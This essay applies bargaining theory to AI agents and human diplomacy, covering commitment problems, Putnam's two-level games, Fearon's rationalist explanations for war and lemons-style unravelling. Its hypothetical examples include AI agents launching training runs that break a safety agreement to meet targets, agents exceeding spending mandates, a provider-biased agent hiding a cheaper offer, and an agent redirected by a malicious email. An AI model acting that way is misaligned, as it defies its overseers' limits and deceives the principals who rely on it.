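# Bargaining through AI agents when the signer cannot guarantee performance

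## Promises made by one party and kept by another

In bargaining through agents, one party agrees to the terms and another has to carry them out. Diplomats have long signed for governments, union leaders for their members, and sales representatives for firms. More recently, AI agents have begun to do the same. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can send messages, place orders and make payments on someone's behalf. The difficulty is that whoever makes the promise may mean it but be unable to ensure that it is kept.

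Suppose a workshop owner tells an AI purchasing agent to buy steel tubing. The agent haggles with a supplier, settles on €9,000 and confirms the order. The owner then sees the confirmation and refuses to pay, but the supplier has already cut the tubing.

Suppose two AI companies sign a safety agreement not to start any training run above a certain size for six months. The managers of one company intend to honour it. But the company's own AI agents manage most of its research computing, and they keep launching runs above the limit because large runs help them meet their targets.

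### Who signs and who performs

A *principal* is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an *agent* acts, and the agent may be a person or an AI system. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses a narrower legal definition from the American Restatement (Third) of Agency, which requires both sides to consent to the relationship and the agent to be under the principal's control and bound to work for the principal's benefit. A program does not consent in that sense. Computer scientists use "agent" more broadly than lawyers do, for any system that changes its environment in pursuit of an objective.

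The terms "principal" and "agent" describe who works for whom, but not who made a promise and who has to keep it. The *signer* is whoever gives the promise in a negotiation, and the *performer* is whoever must carry it out. In the workshop, the agent signs and its principal has to perform, while in the AI company the principal signs and its agents have to perform. A person who sells her own bicycle is both signer and performer.

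A *mandate* is the set of limits within which a principal has authorised an agent to agree to terms. Mandates are rarely complete. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for at most $100 but does not name a courier. The law fills this gap with implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. An agent that passes over a $75 service with recent delivery problems and pays $95 for another is therefore probably within its mandate, but one that pays $150 is not. Real cases can be less clear. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A user who asks for groceries at the best price when bird flu has made eggs scarce may not know whether the instruction covers such a purchase until the bill arrives.

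*Commitment* is more ambiguous. Singh notes in *Commitments for MAS* (multi-agent systems) that older work on AI used the word for a single agent's attachment to a belief or a course of action. The relevant sense in a negotiation is social, in that one party owes the commitment to another. Economists and political scientists speak of a *commitment problem* when a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it.

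### Four reasons why the promised act does not happen

The supplier with the unpaid invoice knows only that no money has come. Quite different things could lie behind that.

The performer may be able to keep the promise but unwilling to. For example, an owner who allowed the agent to spend up to €10,000 and has the money in the bank may refuse to pay because a cheaper offer came in that afternoon.

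The problem in the AI company is a lack of control. The managers want the agreement kept and have told their agents to keep it, but the signer still cannot make the performing party comply.

The signer may also lack the authority to promise. If the owner's limit was €8,000, an agent that agreed to €9,000 exceeded its authority. Riedl and Desai describe a real case in which an airline's chatbot authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed.

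Sometimes the promised act was impossible from the start. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, start from a chatbot that says it will remind the user of something tomorrow, although it has no scheduler and runs only when the user writes. They built a benchmark to measure how often language models make such promises. They also observe that the agent's tools and settings when it makes a promise already determine whether anything can carry it out. This matters for bargaining because anyone who can inspect those settings can discover the problem before relying on the promise. Inspection at signing cannot reveal an owner's later change of heart, because it has not happened yet.

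The supplier can reduce all of this to one number, the *performance probability* p, which is the chance that the promised act happens. But the right precaution depends on why the act might not happen. A penalty for late payment may sway a wavering owner, but it has no effect on a chatbot without a scheduler. A supplier who asks to see the mandate will learn that the limit was €8,000, but very little about whether an owner with a €10,000 limit might change his mind.

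### Voluntary and involuntary defection

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) distinguishes two ways a state can fail to keep its word. *Voluntary defection* is a breach by a party that could have complied but chose not to, which Putnam called "reneging by a rational egoist in the absence of enforceable contracts". *Involuntary defection* is a breach that occurs because the signer could not make the performer comply. Putnam had in mind a leader whose own side fails to ratify the deal. He used "ratification" broadly, for any domestic decision process that the deal needs to take effect, so a deal can fail ratification because labour unions withhold cooperation from an austerity programme as well as because a senate votes no.

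AI agents fit this scheme only loosely. Unlike a parliament that rejects a treaty, an AI agent that launches a forbidden training run may not have made any decision about the agreement. The result is similar for the other company, however, because the people who signed could not deliver what they promised.

Whether a breach is voluntary can depend on the agent's mandate. If the owner set a limit of €10,000, the agent had the authority to promise €9,000, so the owner's refusal is voluntary defection, even though the agent had no say in it. If the limit was €8,000, the owner has broken no promise that he authorised, and his agent is like a minister who negotiates a treaty that parliament then votes down.

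Honesty does not prevent involuntary defection, in which the signer means to keep a promise but cannot. Theories of cooperation suggest that players who expect to meet again have much less reason to cheat, but the prospect of a bad reputation affects the signer's willingness to perform, which is not the problem here. Putnam argues that an official promise may deserve little credence even when breaking it would seriously harm the signer, because the negotiator may be unable to guarantee ratification.

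Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. The Germans and the Japanese irrevocably enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil, and the agreement contained no staging or conditions that might have protected them. This was reckless if voluntary defection was the main danger, because Carter now had every reason to take the gains and do nothing. But the negotiators worried about whether he could deliver, and do not seem to have worried much about whether he would choose to. The American side had to persuade the others both that politics at home limited what the president could promise and that he could do what he said within those limits.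 Carter decided on gradual decontrol in April 1979, and Putnam counts virtually all of the Bonn pledges as kept.

Bonn ended well, but Putnam also describes cases that did not. American negotiators agreed in the Kennedy Round of trade talks to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports for customs duty, but Congress failed to ratify the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not deliver on his promise to President Nixon in a dispute over textiles. Between 1985 and 1987, the Germans feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to cut the budget deficit, however good the president's intentions. Even without a breach, this fear was a key obstacle to economic coordination among the Western powers.

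Putnam also notes that a negotiator may break an agreement voluntarily and claim to have been unable to keep it, and that outsiders may find it hard to tell voluntary from involuntary defection. For example, a company that secretly told its agents to exceed a training limit would probably issue the same apology as a company whose agents exceeded it on their own.

### What a commitment consists of

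Researchers on multi-agent systems, which are systems of many interacting programs, needed an exact notion of a promise for practical reasons. Earlier languages for communication between programs defined a message by the beliefs and intentions of its sender. That is of little use when the programs come from competing makers and none can look inside another. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, therefore defined a commitment as a public record whose state any participant can check. Leaving out its serial number, they write the record as

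C(state, debtor, creditor, content | condition).

The debtor owes the creditor the content once the condition is met. In the steel tubing deal, the owner is the debtor and the supplier is the creditor. The content is "the owner pays €9,000 within 30 days of delivery", and the condition is "the supplier delivers by 1 November". The record starts as *conditional*, becomes *active* when the tubing arrives, and ends as either *fulfilled* or *violated*. Only the creditor can cancel it.

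The content of a commitment includes its deadline, given as a time interval and a mode. The mode determines whether the statement must become true at some moment in the interval or stay true throughout it. Payment only has to happen at some moment, so the commitment is fulfilled as soon as the money arrives and violated if the 30 days run out first. The safety agreement has to hold throughout its six months. A single oversized run violates it at once, but it can't be fulfilled until the six months are over, so the other company has to wait until then for confirmation. Tang and colleagues use a similar record, with the time window and the terms of release as separate entries.

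Tang and colleagues also describe it as a standard result that an agent cannot directly commit another agent, citing Fornara and Colombetti (2004), *A commitment-based approach to agent communication*. The idea goes back at least to the 2002 paper, which says that "one cannot directly commit somebody else". "Result" is too strong a word, because Fornara and Colombetti adopt the claim there as a premise about how promises usually work, without proving it. They also restrict it to settings where neither agent has authority over the other.

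The system applies this premise through rules about who may perform which operation. Only the debtor can create a binding commitment. Any other agent can create at most a *precommitment*, which is in effect a request that names someone else as debtor. *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2003) calls this an *unset* commitment. The proposed debtor can accept the request, refuse it or simply perform the act. A request with a time limit lapses when the limit passes.

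In this notation, the workshop's deal has the owner as debtor and the supplier as creditor, and the purchasing agent does not appear. Without a mandate, the agent's "agreed" can produce at most a precommitment, which the owner is free to reject. A mandate amounts to acceptance in advance, but the basic record has no entry for one, so a supplier would have to establish by other means that it exists.

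The safety agreement is different because a company does have authority over its own AI agents, so the restriction on the premise applies. The company could enter its agents in the record as debtors, but this would change only the record. When an agent launches an oversized run, the state changes to *violated*, and the formalism specifies nothing further because Fornara and Colombetti leave sanctions outside its scope. It is more natural to make the company the debtor and to make the content a statement about what its agents will not do. The performer then appears only inside the content, and the record has no place for p. The record usefully settles who owes what to whom, but a company can owe something it has no means of bringing about.

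### What is different about AI agents

Human agents exceed their mandates too, and human subordinates ignore orders. With software some further problems come in.

The operator of an AI agent can rewrite its instructions, replace its underlying model or change its tools between signature and performance, and a counterparty who sees only the messages may not notice. If the agent promises a reminder on Monday and the operator removes its scheduler on Tuesday, the agent can no longer send it. Operators can also run many copies of an agent at once. If a hundred copies of a purchasing agent each have permission to spend €10,000 from the same account, each may make a promise it could have kept had it been the only copy, but the account may not cover them all.

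People other than the operator can interfere as well. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) notes that a malicious email or web page can redirect an agent that reads it. It also makes the more basic point that instructions, policies and contracts are all text, and text cannot make an agent comply. Training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi are arguing for a technical remedy and so have reason to stress the weakness of the alternatives, but their claim here is modest and hard to dispute.

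The provider, the company that supplies the agent and often runs it, may also have a stake in the bargain. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the provider has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer, and Ciliberto and colleagues add that a client may have no way to inspect how a hired agent makes its choices. This can also affect performance, because an owner who suspects that the agent bargained in somebody else's interest has one more reason to refuse to pay.

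Finally, AI agents are generally not legal persons and cannot be held liable for a breach. In the courier example, a human agent who spent $150 against a $100 limit would owe the principal the extra $50. Riedl and Desai note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents face none. Ciliberto and colleagues doubt that legal status would change much, because a legal duty does not by itself give an AI agent any reason to care about breaking it. The people and companies behind the agent may still be liable, so the tubing supplier has someone to pursue for compensation. Compensation does less for the company that held back its own training for six months while its partner's agents carried on, because money cannot restore the lost time.

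## How doubt about performance shrinks or prevents a deal

A buyer who doubts that a supplier will deliver can offer less for the order. This sometimes solves the problem, but in other cases no price is acceptable to both sides. The explanation starts with a sale in which nobody doubts delivery.

### Reservation prices and the Nash solution

A party's *reservation price* is the worst price it would accept. If the owner of a bicycle would sell for 150 or more and a customer would pay up to 200, any price in between leaves both better off. The gap of 50 is the *surplus*, the total gain from the deal. A surplus makes a deal possible but doesn't determine the price.

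Economists often answer that question with the Nash bargaining solution, which Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), derived from a few general assumptions. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states the problem compactly. Every feasible agreement gives the two players a pair of utilities (x₁, x₂), which measure how much each values the outcome, and S is the set of all such pairs. The point s = (s₁, s₂) gives their utilities in the status quo, when they agree on nothing. Nash's solution is the pair in S with the largest product of gains:

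(x₁ − s₁)(x₂ − s₂).

Choosing the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. The players never settle on one outcome when another would be better for both. Players in identical positions get the same. Rescaling a player's utility does not change which agreement they reach, and neither does removing agreements they would not have chosen. Roth proved that the first condition can be replaced by the requirement that each player ends up strictly better off than in the status quo. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash also derived the solution by modelling the negotiation itself.

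Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different conditions from Nash's and arrived at a different unique solution. In a simple sale where both sides are neutral to risk, meaning they care only about the average amount they end up with, both solutions split the surplus equally and the bicycle sells for 175.

All this assumes that the players will carry out whatever they agree to. If they might not, the value of an agreement is an average over the cases in which they carry it out and the cases in which they don't.

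### A part that may never arrive

In an invented example, a part is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the seller 40 to make. The buyer pays in advance, gets no refund, and spends 20 preparing for the part whether or not it arrives, perhaps by clearing space on a production line. The seller sincerely promises to deliver but does so only with performance probability p, which the seller cannot influence. Both sides know p and are risk-neutral.

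The seller keeps the price in any case and expects to spend 40p on average, so it will accept any price above 40p. The buyer expects to receive a part worth 100p on average and has to spend 20 on preparation, so it will pay up to 100p − 20. The surplus is the difference,

(100p − 20) − 40p = 60p − 20,

which is positive only if p is above 1/3. The Nash solution puts the price halfway between the two limits, at 70p − 10.

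| Performance probability p | Seller needs at least | Buyer pays at most | Surplus | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 70 | 34 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 4 | −10 | −14 | no deal |

When p falls from 1 to 0.9, the price drops by 7. The seller saves 4 of this because it will have to make the part less often, so it loses 3. The buyer also loses 3, so an honest seller bears half the loss from its own unreliability.

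The surplus shrinks faster than p does. Halving p from 1 to 0.5 removes three quarters of the surplus, because the buyer spends the 20 on preparation whether or not the part comes. Without that expense the surplus would be 60p, and the buyer could account for the doubt by offering a lower price, so some price would suit both sides at any p above zero. Doubt therefore rules out a deal only when the buyer also spends money in reliance on the promise.

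If p is 0.2 and everybody knows it, the buyer and the seller rightly make no deal, because there is no gain to share. The outcome is worse when a deal would produce a gain but they cannot reach one.

### When only the seller knows

Suppose half of the sellers deliver with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Each seller knows its own probability, but the buyer knows only the proportions.

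An average seller has a p of 0.5, so the buyer will pay at most 30. Unreliable sellers accept 30, since they expect to spend only 4. Reliable sellers expect to spend 36, so they leave. The buyer can infer that anyone still willing to sell at 30 has a p of 0.1. At that p, the buyer would not take the promise even for free, because preparing costs 20 and the part's expected value is 10. Nobody trades, although the buyer and a reliable seller could have shared a gain of 34.

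*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is about this kind of unravelling. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad used car. In a background paper on the 2001 economics prize, which Akerlof shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

The trouble comes from reliable sellers who know that they are reliable and cannot show it, not from the low average. If every seller had a p of 0.5 and everybody knew it, the buyer and sellers would trade at around 25. They would also trade if the sellers knew as little about their own reliability as the buyer does, because a seller who thinks 0.9 and 0.1 equally likely expects to spend 20. A firm that has never tested its AI agents may therefore find it easier to agree on a price than a firm that has tested them, found them dependable and cannot prove it.

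A reliable seller could announce that its p is 0.9, but an unreliable seller would announce the same thing, because it could then sell for 36 or more a promise that costs it 4 on average to honour. The buyer can't sort the sellers with a cleverer set of offers either. Suppose it offers 36 for the part, and 32 to any seller who admits to being unreliable and goes away. An unreliable seller gains nothing by lying, since 36 less an expected cost of 4 is also 32. But reliable sellers would claim to be unreliable too, because they would get 32 for doing nothing, while selling the part for 36 would only cover their cost of 36.

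Any offer that does not depend on delivery has the same problem, because any price that attracts a reliable seller attracts an unreliable one even more. Theorists call an arrangement *incentive-compatible* if nobody gains by misreporting what they know. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, extended the Nash solution to bargaining with hidden information and required solutions to be incentive-compatible. In the example, no incentive-compatible arrangement produces a trade that both the buyer and the reliable seller would accept, unless some payment depends on whether the part arrives. A bond is such a payment, and an unreliable seller expects to forfeit it far more often than a reliable one.

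Hidden information does not always stop trade. If 60 percent of the sellers were reliable, the average p would be 0.58 and the buyer would pay up to 38, which is enough to keep the reliable sellers in the market. At a price of 37, a reliable seller earns 1 and an unreliable one earns 33. The break-even share of reliable sellers is 57.5 percent, so a modest change in the share the buyer believes to be reliable can determine whether any trade happens.

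Doubt can also discourage sellers from becoming more reliable. Suppose an unreliable seller could raise its p from 0.1 to 0.9 by spending 10 on better controls. If the buyer can verify the improvement, the Nash price of 53 leaves the seller 17 after expected production costs, and 7 after paying for the controls. If the buyer cannot verify it, the price does not change, but the seller is more likely to have to spend 40 making the part, so it does better to stay unreliable.

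Known unreliability, then, lowers the price. Reliability that nobody can verify can destroy the deal.

### The bargaining range between states

Political scientists have worked out much of the same reasoning for war, where the alternative to a deal is a fight. War harms both sides, so some settlement made beforehand should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why the two sides fail to reach one.

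In Fearon's example, two states can split $100 if they agree. Otherwise each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 over war. More generally, suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, A would win a war with probability w, and fighting costs them a and b. Then A will accept any share above w − a, and B will let A have any share below w + b. Fearon calls the range between these limits the *bargaining range*. Its width is a + b, so it always exists if fighting costs anything, the states do not enjoy gambling, and they can divide the prize finely enough.

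States can miss this range because of *private information*, which one side has and the other lacks. If each state is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. But a lack of information explains little by itself, because the states could tell each other what they know. Fearon argues that they have reason to lie. If A asked for less whenever B sounded determined, B would always sound determined, and A would learn nothing. When the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador in July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

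Sometimes a party can also hurt itself by revealing the truth. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence and a plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians might have ruined it. An AI company could face a milder version of this trade-off if proving that it controls its agents requires disclosing security arrangements that an intruder could use.

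### Why a shift in power makes a promise incredible

A commitment problem can arise even when neither side has private information. In Fearon's version, one side will later have a reason to break the bargain, and both sides can foresee this.

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but the fighting destroys a tenth of it. B would win a war this year with probability 0.8. But A is growing quickly, so by next year B's chance will have fallen to 0.2.

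If B attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 180 = 144, which leaves A with an expected 36. Peace would preserve the full 200, so both would do better with a split of 155 for B and 45 for A. That split would require A to hand over the whole 100 this year and 55 next year. But next year A could expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 by fighting, so it will not settle for 45. B can therefore count on at most 28 next year, or 128 in total, and it attacks because that is less than 144.

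Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Without discounting, bargaining fails when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the surplus from peace. In the example, A's amount grows by 36, from 36 to 72, while peace saves only 20. If the shift were slower and A's chance of winning reached only 0.5 next year, A could secure 45 by fighting and could credibly promise B up to 55. B could then get as much as 155 from peace and would have no reason to attack.

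Powell shows that the same condition covers other cases that Fearon had treated separately. A state that gives up the chance to strike first hands that advantage to its opponent, which suddenly shifts power between them. Ceding strategic land can have the same effect. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns feared that Stalin might use them to press for more.

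Fearon stresses that a declining state, like B, fights to escape the peace it would have to accept later. B does not need to think A wicked or fear an attack. Before 1914, Austria and Germany feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for artificial superintelligence. It claims that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state achieves superintelligence. The argument holds only if the shift in power would be both large and fast, and the bargaining model cannot settle that empirical question.

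Private information and commitment problems call for different remedies, and one way to tell them apart is to ask whether better information would help. If the buyer in the parts market learned each seller's p, the reliable sellers would trade again. If B learns more about A's growth, it only becomes surer that it should attack. Powell makes a similar point about 1939, arguing that Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. A purely informational account would instead say that Britain went to war because it was unsure how much would satisfy him and offered too little. Powell adds that many civil wars go on for years after both sides know each other's strength well, which is hard to explain by private information alone.

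Neither mechanism makes failure certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the parts market with 60 percent reliable sellers, for example, a deal still happens despite hidden information.

### When a side is more than one actor

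Fearon treats states as single actors. He says "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject, and he sets aside the possibility that leaders and citizens want different things. He does mention that leaders can make a threat more believable by exposing themselves to political punishment at home if they back down, but he notes that this falls outside a purely unitary model because it assumes an agent who runs the state for a principal.

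Powell models one side as a state with a governing faction and a rival faction, where winning a war improves the government's chances of staying in office. In an invented example, the state has a 0.7 chance of winning a prize worth 100, but fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, so war is worth 63 to the state as a whole. The other country would concede up to 73 to avoid war. If both states were unitary, they would settle between 63 and 73.

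Now suppose that whichever faction is in office takes four fifths of the state's income and leaves the other a fifth. The government expects to stay in office with probability 0.5 after a peaceful settlement and 0.9 after a victory. It therefore expects half of any settlement. From war it expects 63 × 0.74, or about 47, so it will reject any settlement below about 93. The other country will offer at most 73, so the two countries fight. The rival faction would gladly compensate the government for keeping the peace, but once in office it would have no reason to pay.

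In Powell's model, the decision-maker's reservation price can differ from that of the side as a whole, but the model doesn't include subordinates who ignore orders. Its actors break promises because they benefit from doing so. In Putnam's terms, Powell and Fearon both study voluntary defection.

Fearon's $100 example can help show what involuntary defection adds. Suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.6. Attacking first is then worth $40, and being attacked is worth $20. Each side needs at least $40 from peace to keep from attacking first, so the range of workable splits narrows from $30–70 to $40–60. Fearon derives this narrowing in general form, and if the first-strike advantage is large enough, no split is stable.

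Next, let A's leaders be sincere but have imperfect control. With probability p their forces obey, and with probability 1 − p they attack against orders. If B accepts a share x, it gets x when A's forces obey and $20 when they do not. It will keep the peace only if

px + 20(1 − p) ≥ 40, which means x ≥ 20 + 20/p.

B needs $40 if A's leaders have full control of their side, $45 if p is 0.8, and $60 if p is 0.5. A's leaders can offer B at most $60, because they will be tempted to attack deliberately if they keep less than $40. When p is below 0.5, B needs more than $60, so no split holds. The leaders' temptation to attack and their lack of control each reduce the range of splits that would hold, and together they can eliminate it even when neither would alone.

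These two dangers also require opposite changes to the terms. A party that might choose to break a promise needs a larger share, so that keeping the promise pays. If it might break the promise against its will, a larger share for its leaders does not change the chance that it performs. The other side then needs the larger share, as compensation for the risk. Someone who mistakes a control problem for a temptation problem will therefore offer more to the wrong party.

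The same gap appears in writing about AI systems. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a future with several powerful AI systems and no single dominant one. It defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a picture of its future behaviour that matches its own view of itself, or its genuine intentions. By that definition, a perfectly transparent agent with a mistaken view of itself has high commitment ability. Leskelä recognises that an agent may not do what it expects to do, but treats the difference as noise that should ideally be too small to affect the bargaining. For a signer who cannot guarantee performance, the noise may be too large to ignore. Even if A were fully open about its intentions, B would still ask for $45 at a p of 0.8.

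### Can repetition or side payments restore the deal?

Firms that trade every month seem to avoid most of the trouble caused by doubt about performance. A supplier who cheats loses future orders, and payments can resolve many disagreements.

Repeated dealings do not solve the problem of involuntary defection, and they also fail to sustain cooperation in some cases where all parties fully control their actions. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim would be dead. An AI agreement would have the same structure if a single breach gave one side a lasting and decisive lead.

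Caring about the future can even make a deal less likely. In Powell's version of the power-shift model, which has infinitely many rounds, a large enough shift in power leads to war when the states are patient enough, though one might expect patience to support cooperation there. A patient state that expects to weaken gives more weight to the years when it will be the weaker party, so it has more to gain by fighting while it is strong.

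Side payments work well when one side can make them at once. Fearon notes that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley considered buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. If a payment is promised for later, the other side has the same reasons to doubt it as it had to doubt the original promise. In the two-year example, A is already willing to hand over all of this year's 100, but B has no reason to believe it will get next year's 55.

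Doubt about performance can also prevent a deal when the disputed object cannot be divided. Fearon had suggested that some wars might happen because the object, such as a throne, allows no compromise. Powell replies that the states could draw lots for it with the same odds as in a war and avoid the destruction, so a better bargain always exists. But the loser would have to accept the result. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

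In the parts example, the price is already a side payment, and it only moves surplus between buyer and seller. If p is below 1/3, there is no surplus to move. When p is hidden, a lump sum that keeps reliable sellers in the market also attracts unreliable ones. Splitting the trade into smaller orders would help if it let the buyer risk less on each promise.

A rising state can sometimes avoid the problem by giving up part of its future strength now. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack before the balance shifted. This works only if one state can hand the source of power to another, as it can with land. If A's growth had come from its own industry, A might have had nothing suitable to give.

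## Negotiators whose principals can refuse the deal

The tubing supplier learned only after cutting the metal that the workshop owner would not pay. A more cautious supplier would have treated the agent's "agreed" as provisional until the owner confirmed it. Diplomats and union negotiators have long treated agreements this way, and most later research on the practice starts from Putnam's 1988 article.

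### The two-level game

Putnam splits a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, two negotiators reach a provisional agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's side decides whether to ratify it. The ratifiers can only accept or reject the text as it stands, because both sides have to approve the same agreement. Rewriting a clause counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts the change.

A principal's *win-set* is the set of Level I agreements it would ratify. A deal can take effect only if it lies in both principals' win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Ratifiers compare the deal with having no deal, rather than with the deal they would have liked. The less they would lose without a deal, the smaller their win-set. For example, Putnam expects families with two wage earners to be more willing to strike than families with one.

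In practice, negotiation and ratification overlap. Negotiators sound out their principals beforehand, and talks can end without a vote because a refusal is expected. Before the Falklands War, London or Buenos Aires rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets, the deals each side would accept at home, did not overlap.

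The international deal reached at the Bonn summit of 1978 secured approval for policies that had stalled at home. Officials in Chancellor Schmidt's office privately wanted a fiscal stimulus, as did the German trade unions, but they had little hope of overcoming the Finance Ministry and the Bundesbank. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and "let himself be pushed". In Japan and the United States too, a faction used foreign pressure to get through a policy it already favoured. The summit also offered faster growth abroad, and therefore more export jobs, which no domestic vote could provide. This gave some opponents a reason to switch sides.

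A divided principal can be easier to satisfy than a united one. In Putnam's example, 45 percent of voters would accept only deal A, 45 percent would accept only deal B, and 10 percent would accept either. Each deal beats no deal by 55 to 45, so voters would ratify either one. If instead 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent would accept either, voters would reject B. Putnam concludes that binding instructions given before the talks may exclude deals that both sides would have ratified.

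Putnam observes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea talks, the American Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Department of the Interior about mining the seabed. If each group fixes the position on its own issue, the other side will almost certainly reject the package. A firm would make the same mistake with an AI purchasing agent if the finance department set its payment terms, the lawyers its liability terms and the factory its delivery dates, and nobody was allowed to trade one against another.

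### What a strict principal gains and risks

If delivery of the part in the earlier example is certain, any price between 40 and 80 suits both sides, and an equal split gives 60. If the buyer's principal refuses to approve anything above 55, and the seller knows this, the range shrinks to 40–55. An equal split then gives 47.5, so the buyer pays 12.5 less because its agent can agree to fewer prices.

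| Approval limits | Price band | Equal split | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40–80 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Buyer's principal refuses more than 55 | 40–55 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| Seller's principal refuses less than 60 | 60–80 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Both limits | none | no deal | 0 | 0 |

Either principal does well by being strict when the other is not, but if both are strict, they lose a deal that would have produced a gain of 40.

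The figure of 47.5 is based on 55 being the buyer's true reservation price. If everyone knows that the part is still worth 80 to the buyer and that 55 is only a ceiling on approval, the Nash solution sets the price at 55, the closest available price to 60. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 50.9. The buyer gains from the limit in all three cases, by between 5 and 12.5.

Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that when the law limits what an American negotiator can concede, foreigners can see that the negotiator's position is firm, while a negotiator who is free to concede will come under pressure to do so. He also warned that such a position may go beyond what the other side can concede. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Putnam points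 out that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot make this argument as credibly.

By the same logic, a country that cared only about its share of the gains might do best to send a clerk. Putnam therefore thinks it is rational for diplomats to refuse to negotiate with someone of lower rank. A supplier has a similar reason to avoid haggling with an AI agent that can win concessions but cannot accept a deal.

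### Tests of Schelling's conjecture

In political science, the *Schelling conjecture* is the claim that a domestic constraint helps a negotiator. Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification* explains why formal models of it gave conflicting answers. A small win-set (the set of deals the ratifier would accept) rules out bad deals but can also rule out good ones. If only the win-set matters, the ratifier can help or hurt either negotiator.

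In Humphreys's model, a ratifier can turn down a deal she prefers to the status quo because she expects a better one. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and an offer that both accept goes to the ratifier. If she refuses it, the status quo continues for another period and bargaining resumes. Earlier models mostly assumed that ratifiers approve anything better than the status quo, so a ratifier who preferred every possible deal to the status quo had no influence.

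In this model the conjecture holds widely when the status quo is costly, except in extreme cases where the negotiators are very impatient and what they are bargaining over is hard to divide. The effect also disappears if each player cares only about its own separate share, but even slight concern for the rest of the outcome, which people usually have about a border or a trade policy, is enough to preserve it. An owner who would rather pay 60 than go without the part might likewise refuse 60 if he expects the seller to lower the price to 55. But a seller with other customers may not make another offer, and the model excludes this possibility because bargaining always resumes after a refusal.

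Results also change when both sides face constraints. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, finds that a highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither side were constrained, provided the other side's constraint is low or medium. With incomplete information, the opposite of the conjecture can happen.

Elections can reverse the advantage too. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models a leader who negotiates abroad while voters at home decide whom to trust with future talks. It shows that the supposed advantage of hawks can lead them to reject deals that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, to accept worse deals than doves would.

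Evidence from real negotiations is harder to interpret. Meunier and co-authors studied trade talks between the European Union and the United States, and attribute the EU's frequent successes to the bargaining power that its institutions give its negotiators. This fits the conjecture, because those institutions also constrain the negotiators. When Putnam wrote, for example, a change to the Common Agricultural Policy needed the unanimous approval of the member states' ministers. But American negotiators had to satisfy Congress, so both sides were constrained, and a good outcome for the EU could have other causes, such as the size of its market.

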